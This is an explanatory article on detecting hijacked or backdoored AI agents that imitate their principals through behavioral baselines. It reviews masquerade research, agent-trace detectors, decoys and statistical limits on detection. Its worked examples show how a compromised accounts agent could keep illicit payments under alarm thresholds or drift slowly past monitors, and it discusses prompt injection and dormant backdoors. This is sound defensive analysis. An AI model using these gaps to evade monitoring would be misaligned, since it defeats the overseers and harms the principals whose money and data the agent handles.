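# Behavioral anomaly detection against compromised agents that imitate their principals

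## How behavioral detection works and what a compromised agent changes

Behavioral anomaly detection is a way to find misuse of a computer system without knowing beforehand what it will look like. Software builds a baseline, a statistical model of how an account normally behaves, and raises an alarm when new activity departs from it by more than a set amount. Banks use the method against stolen cards, and employers use it against stolen passwords and dishonest staff, usually through products called user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA). It is meant for cases that passwords and permissions can't catch, where whoever is acting has already shown valid credentials and only their behavior is left to examine.

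Behavioral detection was developed for human users, but accounts are now also used by AI agents. An agent is software built on a language model that acts on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal, using access the principal has given it. An agent that handles someone's mail and files can read most of what an impostor would want to know about that person's habits. An attacker who takes control of the agent therefore has the right credentials and may also be able to imitate the principal's behavior. Some security researchers expect misuse to leave a trace however careful the attacker is, while others expect a good enough imitation to leave none. Still others would rely less on behavior and either require signed evidence of what software the agent is running or restrict the agent to the task its principal set.

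### Building a baseline

James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consulting study for a customer whose machines already kept accounting logs, laid out the method in a form that products still follow. In one example, the study counts each user's logons per hour on two days about 20 days apart, then adds up the squared hourly differences. Five users score 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41. With a cutoff between 11 and 41, the program reports two of them. For other measurements, such as connection time or the amount of data read, the study compares a session with the average of earlier sessions that used the same files, and reports anything more than 2.58 standard deviations away. If the measurements follow a bell curve, about 1% of innocent sessions fall that far out (the study gives 5%), so an alarm was only a reason to investigate.

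Microsoft Sentinel, a present-day system, has the same parts. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes how Sentinel builds profiles of users, machines, network addresses and applications from the logs that an organization's systems already produce. Microsoft's reference pages list the features it measures, which are the action, application, browser, device, internet provider, country and resource. Each has its own lookback period. Sentinel checks 180 days of history to decide whether a user is opening a resource for the first time, 90 days for a new country, 30 for a new browser, and 10 to decide whether an action is uncommon for that user. It also compares the user's activity with that of peers and the whole organization, and produces a score from 0 to 10. A second family of detectors trains on specific kinds of event, typically for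 7 to 21 days, and flags an anomaly when a score passes a threshold. Microsoft cautions that these anomalies do not by themselves indicate malicious or even suspicious behavior.

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate, which is the share of malicious cases that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of legitimate cases that it flags. The false-alarm rate at a given detection rate depends on how regular the user's behavior is. Anderson's study already noted that "outside normal hours" means nothing for someone who logs on at every hour of the day.

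The choice of features matters even more, since a detector cannot respond to anything the features leave out. In *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach*, Ben Salem and Stolfo sorted Unix commands into 14 categories and counted categories instead of individual commands. A user who switches compilers then causes no alarm, because both compilers are in the same category. For a second detector, on Windows, they divided activity into ten-second intervals and recorded seven numbers for each, including the counts of search actions, new processes and open document editors. They counted searches because they conjectured that people who do not know a file system, as intruders would not, have to look around in it. The detector learned what region those seven numbers normally occupy from the first three quarters of each user's own data, without any examples of attacks.

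### A worked example

Ben Salem and Stolfo's first detector scores activity with the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. As they define it,

$$H = \sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share of actions in category $i$ in one period and $q_i$ the share in the other. (Textbooks usually halve the sum and take a square root, which leaves the ranking unchanged.) Identical proportions give 0, and two periods with no category in common give 2.

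During a hypothetical accounts agent's training period, 70% of its actions were reading invoices, 25% were writing ledger entries and 5% were making payments. Here are two later days.

| Action | Baseline | Day 1 | Adds to score | Day 2 | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | 70% | 60% | 0.004 | 40% | 0.042 |
| Writing ledger entries | 25% | 25% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Making payments | 5% | 15% | 0.027 | 35% | 0.135 |
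| **Score** | | | **0.03** | | **0.18** |

With a threshold of 0.05, only the second day raises an alarm. The square roots give extra weight to changes in rare actions. On day 1, invoice reading fell by ten percentage points and payments rose by ten, but the payments account for nearly all of the score. The threshold still allows many extra payments. If the agent takes 200 actions a day, it normally makes 10 payments, and on day 1 it made 30 without raising an alarm. If the extra payments replace invoice reading, the agent can make up to 37 payments in a day before the next one raises an alarm.

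The more serious gap is that the score does not include the payee, amount or purpose of a payment. A day split exactly 70/25/5 on which all ten payments go to a thief's bank account scores zero. So does a day with ten times the usual number of actions in the usual proportions, and so does any reordering of the same actions. A better detector would add features for some of this, such as whether a payment is the first to that payee. Purpose is harder to add because a payment log does not normally record why the agent made the payment.

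The example compares a day with a fixed baseline, the simplest way to use the formula. Ben Salem and Stolfo instead compared each window of 50 commands with the window that starts one command later. They averaged the result over blocks of 100 commands and set each user's threshold at 95% of the largest distance in that user's first 5,000 commands. Their version responds to abrupt change but would not detect a drift slow enough to keep every step small, which a comparison with a fixed baseline would eventually detect.

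### Baselines for agents

The same arithmetic can also be applied to agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) uses ten behavioral features that do not depend on the names of an agent's tools, including the length of a run, the variety of tools called, the share of calls that write rather than read, and the length of the results returned. Microsoft now keeps baselines for agents with identities on its Entra platform. It flags an agent that accesses unusual resources, signs in much more often than usual, tries and fails to access something it is not authorized to use, or signs in on behalf of a user whose account already looks suspect. All of these checks run offline, so they inform an investigation or a later decision to block the agent but do not stop the action as it happens.

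That baseline covers sign-ins and access, so it captures less than a baseline of the agent's decisions would. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says that tracking an agent's decisions over time could reveal drift, but that this requires keeping baselines across sessions, which current agent deployment frameworks do not provide for.

Many agents have no identity of their own and act under the user's login. The log then mixes the person's actions with the agent's, and a baseline trained on it describes the two together. If the agent was already working on the account before the training period, the baseline treats its behavior in that period as normal.

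### Masqueraders, insiders and compromised agents

Research on behavioral detection has mostly focused on masqueraders, outsiders acting under someone else's credentials. In *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo argue that profiling should work against masqueraders because "behavior is not something that can be easily stolen." Stealing a card number, for example, does not reveal what the victim buys, how often or from whom. Ben Salem and Stolfo report good detection results under what they call their key assumption, that the masquerader does not know the victim's habits. They leave mimicry, where the intruder deliberately acts like the victim, outside the scope of their work.

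The survey contrasts the masquerader with the "traitor", or malicious insider, who uses their own credentials and knows the systems well. Because a traitor may behave normally throughout, the survey expresses doubt that looking for changes in behavior is the best strategy against them and suggests decoys and traps instead. Anderson's 1980 study had reached a similar conclusion, ranking masqueraders as easier to detect than legitimate users who misuse their access. Masquerade adds "extra" use to the victim's own, so it should show up in the hours, frequency or volume of activity. Misuse by a legitimate user may add nothing extra, and Anderson thought no satisfactory statistical method could detect it when it was small.

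A compromised agent is one that serves an attacker's aims while its credentials stay valid. It fits neither description well.

| | Access | Knowledge of the principal's habits | Device and session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masquerader | The victim's credentials, stolen or left open | Little, on the usual assumption | Often the attacker's device and a new session; sometimes the victim's own machine |
| Malicious insider | Their own credentials | Complete, since the habits are their own | Their own |
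| Compromised agent | Credentials that the principal gave the agent | Potentially extensive, through the mail, files and past tasks the agent can read | The agent's usual ones, unless the attacker has copied its token elsewhere |

A compromised agent serves an outsider's purpose, as a masquerader does, but acts from an insider's position. Anderson's "extra" use may also be missing, because an agent already working on the account can do the harmful thing during an ordinary job, or in place of part of it, without an additional session. The table cannot establish whether the attacker can use the agent's access to the principal's records to imitate the principal convincingly, since access to the mail archive does not reveal which features the detector measures.

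A compromised agent may count as an insider threat, depending on the definition. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defense think tank, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access for unauthorized purposes, and argues that the definition works for AI systems if "entity" replaces "person". That definition fits an agent that someone has altered to steal, but it fits less well when an agent carries out a forged instruction as if its principal had sent it. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, fits the second case better because it covers harm done through authorized access, whether malicious, complacent or unintentional.

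### Three routes to compromise

The evidence available for detection depends on how the attacker got in. People often reach wrong conclusions about detection because they assume one route of entry when reasoning about another.

**Stolen tokens used elsewhere.** A token is data that a service issues after a login and then accepts in place of the password. An attacker who copies an agent's token can use it from another machine while the agent keeps working as before. This route is the closest to classic masquerade and leaves similar traces. Microsoft has a detection for tokens with an unusual lifetime or with a location, application, network address or browser signature that is unexpected for the user. It warns that this detection has historically been noisier than its others and that, even after improvements, some flagged sessions are more likely than usual to be false alarms. Still, an attacker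 using this route has to match the agent's device and network as well as its pattern of work.

**Altered agent software or settings.** The attacker changes the agent's model weights, its configuration or the code around the model. The agent still runs on its usual machine, in its usual session, with its own token. *Bounded Agents* (2026) covers this case with an adversary who fully compromises one sub-agent, one tool server or the orchestrator (the component that assigns work to the others). The survey of agent threats highlights the dormant backdoor, a behavior hidden in the weights that stays off until a trigger appears. Almost by definition, there is no anomaly to find before then. According to the survey, monitoring also cannot distinguish the triggered response from intended behavior without knowledge of the trigger. That seems too strong, since a triggered agent that starts paying a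 new account has departed from any baseline that records payees, even if nobody knows the trigger.

**Planted content.** In prompt injection, the attacker puts text in an email, web page or file that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't change the agent or steal anything. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes this failure as a breach of "source authorization", because the agent acted on a command from an unauthorized source. A request to delete content may be legitimate when it comes from the user but not when it appears in a web page the user wanted summarized, though the resulting deletions would look identical in a log. The evidence is in what the agent read and how its next actions relate to the task, since this route involves no strange device or modified file.

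The same attack can belong to either of the last two routes, depending on which agent is considered. If an attacker alters one agent in a team, the messages it sends are planted content for the next agent, whose own software is intact. According to the survey of agent threats, cryptographic signatures on the messages do not help, because the altered agent can sign them properly.

### The hijacked authorized agent

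*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) gives the clearest definition of the planted-content case. The paper covers high-performance computing, where researchers share large clusters and have begun to let agents inspect failed jobs, repair scripts and submit new work under the researchers' own accounts. Li calls an agent hijacked when content it meets in ordinary operation causes it to act outside its assigned task, even though the account and the agent's tool settings permit each action. Every command carries valid credentials, but the sequence of commands no longer serves the user's job.

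In Li's example, a user who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The agent has to read logs to do this, and someone has planted instructions in one of them. The agent follows the instructions and reads project B's data or launches an unrelated job. The operating system and the scheduler may record only permitted activity by that user. The agent has gone beyond the debugging task, but clusters do not usually store a task's limits in a form that software could check.

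The assumptions are deliberately narrow. The user launches the agent on purpose, for a specific task. The agent's access is valid and correctly set up, and the scheduler, the control systems and any monitoring are trustworthy. The attacker has no administrator access and does not touch the model's weights; the only foothold is influence over what the agent will read, execute or receive. Li lists five ways to get that foothold:

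- a scientific file that the agent will open, such as a simulation log or a README
- the output and diagnostics that surround a scheduled job
- the description or output of a tool
- shared storage, such as scratch space or a cache
- another agent that exchanges messages or files with this one

An attacker who starts with more than this, such as unauthorized file system access, has exploited an ordinary access control failure, which Li treats as a different problem. Li's position paper reports no attack success rates, so it shows that the case is coherent but provides little evidence of how often such an attack would succeed.

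Li then describes the limits of the controls that computing centers already have. Authentication verifies who the user is, but not whether an action began with the user's request or with injected text. File permissions determine which resources the account may open, but not whether the current task needs them. Tools that monitor data leaving the site can miss a disclosure inside a normal request to an approved language model. Even a complete log of the agent's actions does not show whether a given action followed from the task or from the injected text. *Bounded Agents* identifies a similar gap in access control generally, which evaluates each request separately. Reading a confidential document and sending an external message may each be acceptable, but doing one after the other can leak the document's contents.

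Li's list of controls does not include behavioral baselines, and in the project example their usefulness would depend heavily on the user. If the researcher has not opened project B for a year, a check like Sentinel's, which looks back 180 days for first-time access to a resource, would flag the read. If the researcher works on both projects every day, perhaps with the same agent, then reading project B is normal for the account, as are the hour and the machine. A baseline of the account's habits would not flag the read, which is wrong only because today's task was to debug project A.

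## The case that misuse still leaves a trace

An attacker takes over an account to get something its principal would not have agreed to, such as a payment to a different payee or a document sent to a different reader. However closely the attacker copies the principal's habits, at least one action has to serve the attacker's purpose. On this view, a detector needs to recognize only that action, not the impostor.

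People who hold this view expect agents to be easier to watch than humans. An agent that handles invoices has a narrower job than the accountant who set it up, so fewer actions are normal for it. Its logs can also be more complete. An employee can read a document on screen and repeat it over the phone, but an agent works by calling tools (programs that send mail, move money or open files), and software can record every call with its inputs, its result and its place in the sequence. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* likewise treats the record of tool calls as a natural place to look, because a hijacked agent has to act through its tools.

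Companies that sell behavioral analytics agree, though they have a commercial interest in doing so. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a security executive at the vendor Exabeam argues that behavior often indicates a compromise better than credentials do, and that each agent needs its own baseline of the applications, data and privileges it normally uses. Microsoft, also a vendor, already builds baselines for individual agents. But the Exabeam executive concedes that agents may legitimately work at 3 a.m. and call dozens of services within seconds, and that companies are likely to keep widening what agents may do. Working hours and volume are therefore much less useful for spotting misuse by agents than by people, so an agent's baseline has to rest mainly on what it does.

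There is some evidence that a normal mix of programs is harder to fake than normal timing. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware that adapts to behavioral defenses, found that the malware could roughly halve the gap between its timing and that of normal activity, from 1.05 to 0.54 on a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. To match the normal mix of programs, it would have had to run many it had no use for, which could have drawn attention. A compromised agent has an advantage over malware here because it already uses the account's normal tools every day.

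The argument about purpose shows that some action must differ in its aim, but the action will raise an alarm only if it also differs in something the detector records, and by more than the account's ordinary variation. Whether it does is an empirical question, and much of the older evidence comes from experiments on people.

### Telling users apart by their commands

For years the standard test was a set of Unix commands that Schonlau and colleagues collected from 70 users, 15,000 commands each. They randomly chose 50 users as targets and used the other 20 as intruders. They left each target's first 5,000 commands unaltered for training and inserted blocks of 100 intruder commands into the remaining 10,000, up to 24 blocks per target. A detector had to identify the inserted blocks.

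Ben Salem and Stolfo tabulate results for eleven methods. Detection rates run from 26.8% to 75.8%, and false-alarm rates from 1.3% to 7.7%. Six of the methods give an idea of the range:

| Method | What it compares | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence match | The last 10 commands with every run of 10 in the user's history | 26.8% | 3.7% |
| Compression | How well new commands compress together with old ones | 34.2% | 5.0% |
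| Uniqueness | Use of commands that few or no other users issue | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | How often one command follows another | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| Naive Bayes with expectation-maximization | How often the user issues each command, with earlier scores open to revision | 75.0% | 1.3% |
| Semi-global alignment | New commands lined up with old ones, as biologists line up genetic sequences | 75.8% | 7.7% |

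Even the better methods missed about a quarter of the intruders' blocks, and it was hard to catch more without raising more false alarms. One version of Ben Salem and Stolfo's own method, which trained on each user's data alone, flagged 94.8% of the intruders' blocks but also 60.68% of the legitimate ones. *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012) includes a later table that lists a method with 97.4% detection and 2.6% false alarms. Those two figures add up to exactly 100%, as do the two for a variant of the same method, so the 2.6% may be the share of intruders missed instead of the false alarm rate.

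The "intruders" in the Schonlau data were users doing their own work, and the researchers later spliced their commands into other users' records. That is why Ben Salem and Stolfo describe the data as simulating impersonation. None of these users was trying to steal anything or look like the victim, so a detector that does well on the data has only learned to tell one user's commands from another's. A real thief might be easier to spot than a stranger doing routine work, because of what the thief is after, or harder, because the thief may be imitating the victim. Researchers can't test either possibility with the Schonlau data.

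The dataset has other defects, which Ben Salem lists from Roy Maxion's work. Some users' records cover a few days and others several months, and it is unclear whether the users had similar jobs. The logging program recorded each command when it finished, not when the user typed it, which undermines any method that relies on order. It also left out the commands' arguments, such as which file a user opened. When Maxion tried a different dataset that included arguments, detection rose by more than 15% and false alarms by about 21%, and the overall trade-off between the two improved. This modestly supports the claim that fuller logs help.

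### The search-behavior study

Ben Salem and Stolfo staged a theft to collect data from masqueraders with a motive. Thirty-four computer science students first ran a sensor on their own Windows computers for an average of five days, which produced more than a million records per student. Fourteen students then played masqueraders. Each had 15 minutes on an unfamiliar file system containing realistic patent applications, personal records and account credentials. In the scenario, they had money troubles and a grudge against the computer's owner, a co-worker who had won an undeserved promotion, and their task was to find anything they could use for financial gain. They were not told to search the files and could read the owner's email instead.

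The detector computed seven features every ten seconds. Five describe activity: search actions, other actions, actions started by the user rather than the system, windows touched and new processes. The other two describe context by counting all the processes and document editors that were running. Ben Salem and Stolfo used a one-class support vector machine to learn each user's normal range. It maps the training examples into a space with many more dimensions, finds the boundary that separates them from the origin by the widest margin, and treats anything on the wrong side as abnormal.

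| Features | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| How often each application ran | 88.1% | 39.1% |
| The five activity features | 86.24% | 12.58% |
| All seven features | 100% | 0.1% |

With all seven features, the detector caught all the masqueraders at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which Ben Salem and Stolfo describe as far better than any earlier published result. The last step of the improvement should be treated with caution because it came entirely from the two context features. The masqueraders worked in separate sessions on a prepared file system, so the models may have flagged them partly because a different number of programs was running. Ben Salem and Stolfo limit the result to cases where the masquerader logs in and starts a new session. An attacker who hijacks an agent in the middle of its work starts no new session, so the five-feature result is a better guide to that case.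 With five features, the detector flagged about one in eight innocent intervals. In Ben Salem's later work, with 18 normal users and 40 simulated masqueraders, search profiling again detected all the masquerade activity, with a false-alarm rate of 1.12%.

Both versions rest on Ben Salem and Stolfo's key assumption, that a masquerader is "unlikely to know how the victim behaves". The fourteen students had a motive to steal and were also unfamiliar with the victim, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two, but the emphasis on searching suggests that unfamiliarity accounted for much of the result. An agent that has spent months filing its principal's documents has little need to search. If it does, it may also search on ordinary days, in which case its baseline already allows for it.

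Even when a compromised agent knows every habit of its principal, the attacker's goal may require an action that stands out, such as paying a new payee or opening a confidential folder for the first time. Looking for such actions only helps if the attacker needs something outside the account's routine.

### Detectors built for agents

Newer detectors model the agent's work directly. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, learn what an agent normally does from its tool calls, which they log at a network gateway without seeing its instructions or its reasoning. One of their test agents works for a clinic. It reads a patient's symptoms, fetches a list of valid keywords, asks a tool which departments fit, and then fetches the checklist for each department. TraceAegis builds a model of this in three steps and then uses it to check new activity:

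1. It assigns each tool to a level according to the order of calls in normal records. Tools that appear in either order, such as the orthopedics and psychiatry checklists, share a level.
2. It cuts each record into short units that follow the levels. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort produces one unit that ends in orthopedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
3. A language model summarizes similar units as a rule, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopedics.
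4. When a new record arrives, TraceAegis checks whether each of its units has occurred before. If they all have, a language model checks whether the conditions in the rules hold. A failure at either stage raises an alarm.

An agent that calls orthopedics before looking at the symptoms fails the check on order. An agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes that check but fails the check on conditions.

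Liu and colleagues tested this on the clinic agent and on a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal records for each. Half of the abnormal records contained new sequences of tool calls, produced by out-of-scope requests or malicious tool responses. The other half kept a familiar sequence but broke the logic, for instance by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. TraceAegis did best on the clinic agent with the language model DeepSeek-V3, where it detected 96.3% of the abnormal records and 96.7% of its alarms were correct. Across five language models and both agents, its F1 score (which combines those two percentages) ranged from 0.739 to 0.965. The same language models without TraceAegis scored between 0.512 and 0.865. Liu and colleagues don't give false-alarm rates, but their figures for DeepSeek-V3 imply about 3% for the clinic agent and 7% for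 the purchasing agent.

In the purchasing agent test, TraceAegis caught all 150 attacks with a new sequence of tool calls, with every language model. Of the 150 attacks with a familiar sequence, it caught between 64 and 130, depending on the model. The second group was the closest in the test to imitation, because the agent called its tools in a normal order and only the content was wrong.

Liu and colleagues also ran TraceAegis during a security exercise at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 deliberately abnormal sequences (94.3%) and picked out 14 clearly abnormal instructions among 1,087 tool responses. Liu and colleagues report no test in which an attacker knew the learned rules and tried to stay within them. Such tests are rare in this field. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors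 of Hijacked LLM Agents* audited eleven evaluations of such detectors, including this one, and found that only one, for a system called Praetor, tested the detector against attackers who adapt.

The results support the premise about narrow jobs, since both benchmark agents follow set procedures. A normal record contains about five tool calls for the clinic agent and nine for the purchasing agent. An assistant that handles whatever its principal sends has no such procedure for a detector to learn. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) adds that TraceAegis needs labeled templates for each scenario, and mentions another detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic records, that flagged 66.7% of benign activity.

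High scores may also reflect how researchers built the test data. In the audit's own experiments, none of five detectors trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another, AgentDojo. The same designs did much better when trained and tested within AgentDojo. But five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of AgentDojo's compromised records and in no benign one, so a detector could score well by spotting those phrases without learning how a hijacked agent behaves. Attackers also control some of the features that detectors use. When the researchers changed the length of the planted text, one detector's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%, although they did not check whether the altered attacks would still have worked.

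One monitor, AlignmentCheck, did carry over to AgentDojo. It is a language model with fixed instructions, and it compares each action with what the user asked for, without using a baseline. Given one compromised and one benign record, it would score the compromised one as more suspicious about 93% of the time. This suggests that misuse may be easier to detect by comparing an agent's actions with its task than by comparing them with its usual behavior.

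### Decoys

Researchers have also tried to provoke a trace. The best-known way is to plant a decoy, a file or password with no legitimate use, so that any contact with it is suspicious. Ben Salem placed decoy documents with tempting contents among a user's real files. The user, unlike a masquerader, knows which files are decoys. In her user studies, well-placed decoys exposed all masquerade activity within ten minutes. Combining them with the search-behavior detector cut its false-alarm rate from 1.12% to 0.77%. She argues that the combination also makes imitation harder, since an intruder who searches like the owner can still open a decoy. She assumes that the attacker doesn't know whether the system contains decoys.

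That assumption is harder to rely on when an agent can read the same files. An agent that doesn't know which documents are decoys may open them during legitimate work, such as indexing a folder. If the defender gives it a list of decoys, an attacker who controls the agent can get the list too. The defender could hide the decoys from the agent altogether, but then the decoys couldn't expose its misuse.

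*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) reports several of these problems in a small laboratory setup. An attacking agent ignored every decoy beside its path, found a real key that the server was leaking, and exported the protected records in six requests. Ghifiardi then removed the leak and put a fake key in its place. In a new test, a different attacking agent used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions and lost its access each time. Closing the leak without adding a decoy had already cut successful thefts from 20 out of 20 to none, so the decoy's contribution was detection. In a further run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, used it instead, and lost its access too. In another, a legitimate agent saw the fake key and left it alone. The tests used small models and few runs, so they show that legitimate agents can use a fake key but not how often they would.

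An attacker may also learn to recognize decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that identified 97% of certain fake servers when it had clues about what to look for, and 19% without them. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), decoy passwords and keys often lack details specific to the organization, and a skilled attacker can notice this. An agent that reads the organization's mail every day has many genuine details to compare with the decoys.

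Decoys look more promising when the attacker controls only what the agent reads, as in prompt injection. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) added fake tools with names like "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server" to an agent's real ones, planted fake credentials, and checked payees, recipients and web addresses against a list of approved values. These defenses caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini, with no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs on GPT-4o-mini. The paper also tested attackers with varying knowledge of the defenses, up to full knowledge of all three layers. The defenses still caught all 43 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5-mini refused every attempt. On two open models, they missed 7 of 41 successful attacks. Agents often triggered a trap even when the attack warned them about it.

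This is better evidence than most detectors have, but the list of approved values accounts for much of the result. In the main test on GPT-4o-mini, the list fired 120 times and the fake tools 15 times. The list restricts what the agent may do, regardless of its usual behavior. Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that an attack using approved tools, valid values and approved recipients would pass every layer.

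### Randomized detectors and changed situations

An imitator who knows exactly how a detector works can aim only to pass its checks. One response is to make the detector unpredictable. *Masquerade mimicry attack detection* (2011) examined how a resourceful masquerader could escape an ordinary anomaly detector, and then tried adding randomness to the detector. A second algorithm, which did considerably better, assumes that the intruder may have padded an attack with normal-looking activity and estimates whether any part of the record would be anomalous by itself. Ben Salem pursued a related idea by choosing different features for each user, and found that this made the models more accurate and less vulnerable to mimicry.

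These measures hide the detector but not the principal's habits. They should work against an attacker who matches a few known features and neglects the rest. They help less against an agent that keeps doing its real job and adds one harmful action of an ordinary kind, such as paying an existing supplier for work that never took place. The surrounding activity is genuine, and the harmful action may not look anomalous even in isolation.

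Liebald, Roth and colleagues, in *Proactive Detection of Insider Attacks*, take a different approach and change the situation. They reason that someone who has learned to imitate an engineer on a normal day won't know how the engineer reacts when something goes wrong. Their detector therefore occasionally fakes a problem, such as a database error, and watches the response. For a user called Alice, it adds up how surprising each step is and raises an alarm when

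$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log P(x_i, m_i \mid \text{earlier steps}, \text{Alice}) > \theta$$

where $x_i$ is the user's action at step $i$, $m_i$ is the situation that the detector has created, and $\theta$ is the threshold. Steps that would be improbable for Alice in that situation add the most to the total.

Liebald and colleagues simulated 20 users and an imitator that learned each victim's normal behavior from the same data as the detector. An ordinary detector misjudged 42.7% of the blocks of activity, not much better than a coin toss. Changing the situation at random reduced the error to 1.9%, but it meant interfering with about 83% of all steps. When they limited interference to about half of the steps, the best strategy had an error of 10.7%. They also tested the idea on real mouse movements by delaying the pointer or changing its speed. A script that imitated the victim defeated the ordinary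 detector almost every time with only a quarter of the victim's training data. The detector that used these changes caught the script every time, even when the script had all of the data.

The imitator in these tests knew the victim's normal behavior but nothing about how the victim handles the unexpected. An agent with years of its principal's mail may know a good deal about that too, including how the principal dealt with past outages and errors. The method has a more basic problem when the detector is watching the agent's own behavior, because it works by revealing that somebody else is acting. If an attacker copies the agent's token and uses it from other software, that software may well react differently to a faked error. After a prompt injection, however, the same model is still acting with the same tools, and it may react to a faked error as it always has.

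A test for a hijacked agent therefore has to change something connected to its purpose. Rassul and Rashid describe a defense called MELON that comes close to this. It runs the agent's actions a second time with key data hidden and checks whether the agent behaves differently. They report that it catches most attacks, but it has a 9.28% false-alarm rate and doubles the computation.

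## The case that a good imitator leaves no trace

A detector can only compare what it records. If a compromised agent produces the same records as an uncompromised one, the detector can't tell them apart. If the records are nearly the same, even the best detector will either miss most of the misuse or raise many false alarms. People who take this position claim that detection gets worse as imitation gets better, and that building a better detector can't prevent this. They can hold this view without believing that today's attackers imitate well.

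The worry that a good imitator leaves no trace predates AI agents. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) introduced the term "mimicry attack" for an idea Wagner and Dean had briefly sketched the year before, and asked researchers to judge detectors against adversaries who adapt. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, one interviewed expert recommends anomaly detection as the best available way to find unfamiliar threats, but warns that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal behavior. This is only one expert's opinion, but part of it follows from elementary probability.

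### The limit for a single record

Suppose a detector receives one record of an agent's activity, which could be a single action or a year's log. The agent's records follow a probability distribution $P$ when it works normally and another distribution, $Q$, when an attacker controls it.

1. Every detector divides the possible records into those that raise an alarm and those that don't. Let $A$ be the set that raises an alarm.
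2. The false-alarm rate is $P(A)$, the probability that a normal record falls in $A$. The detection rate is $Q(A)$, the same probability for a compromised agent.
3. The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is by definition the largest gap between $P$ and $Q$ on any set of records.
4. Since $A$ is one such set, the gap between $Q(A)$ and $P(A)$ can't be larger than that.

Therefore

$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false-alarm rate} + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

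Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, state this limit for software that monitors AI agents' programs. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies it to tools for detecting AI-written essays. In Garland's example, the distance is 0.05 and the university tolerates 1% false alarms, so no tool can catch more than 6% of the AI-written essays.

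The distance is also easy to calculate when the possibilities are few:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)| = 1-\sum_x \min\{P(x),Q(x)\}.$$

The last sum is the overlap between the two distributions, and Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains total variation as what the overlap leaves out. Total variation is 1 if the two distributions have no record in common and 0 if they are identical, as they are for an agent with a dormant backdoor until the trigger appears.

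In the earlier example, the accounts agent's mix of invoice reading, ledger entries and payments moved from 70/25/5 to 60/25/15 on day 1. For a single action, the distance between the two mixes is half of (0.10 + 0 + 0.10), or 0.10. No rule that sees only the category of one action can have a detection rate more than ten percentage points above its false-alarm rate. A detector that raises an alarm at every payment reaches this limit, with a detection rate of 15% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

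### Many actions

Detectors usually see more than one action, and small differences add up. Total variation is awkward to calculate for long records, so Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, take a detour. Their problem is how much a radio operator can transmit without a listener noticing anything beyond the usual noise, which has the same mathematical form. They use relative entropy, also known as KL divergence:

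$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, had already used relative entropy to measure how well someone has hidden a message inside an innocent-looking one. It has two useful properties. For $n$ independent actions with the same distribution, the total is simply $n$ times the figure for one action. And Pinsker's inequality, which holds with $P$ and $Q$ in either order, turns the total back into a limit on total variation. Together they give

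$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false-alarm rate} + \sqrt{\frac{n\cdot \mathrm{KL}}{2}}.$$

A careful attacker's actions might each differ from normal by 0.0002 nats. For the accounts agent, that means raising payments from 5% of actions to about 5.44% and reading correspondingly fewer invoices. At 200 actions a day, the agent makes about nine extra payments in ten days. Over 100 actions, no detector's detection rate can exceed the company's allowed false-alarm rate of 0.1% plus $\sqrt{100 \times 0.0002/2} = 0.1$, or about 10% in total. The limit rises to about 50% at 2,500 actions and passes 100% at 10,000, where it no longer constrains detection.

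These are upper limits, and a real detector may fall far below them. For a difference this small, a bell curve fairly approximates the detection rate, at the same false-alarm rate, of the best possible detector, which would know both distributions exactly.

| Actions | Days | Ceiling on detection | Best possible detector (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 2,500 | 12.5 | 50% | 2% |
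| 10,000 | 50 | None | 14% |
| 40,000 | 200 | None | 82% |

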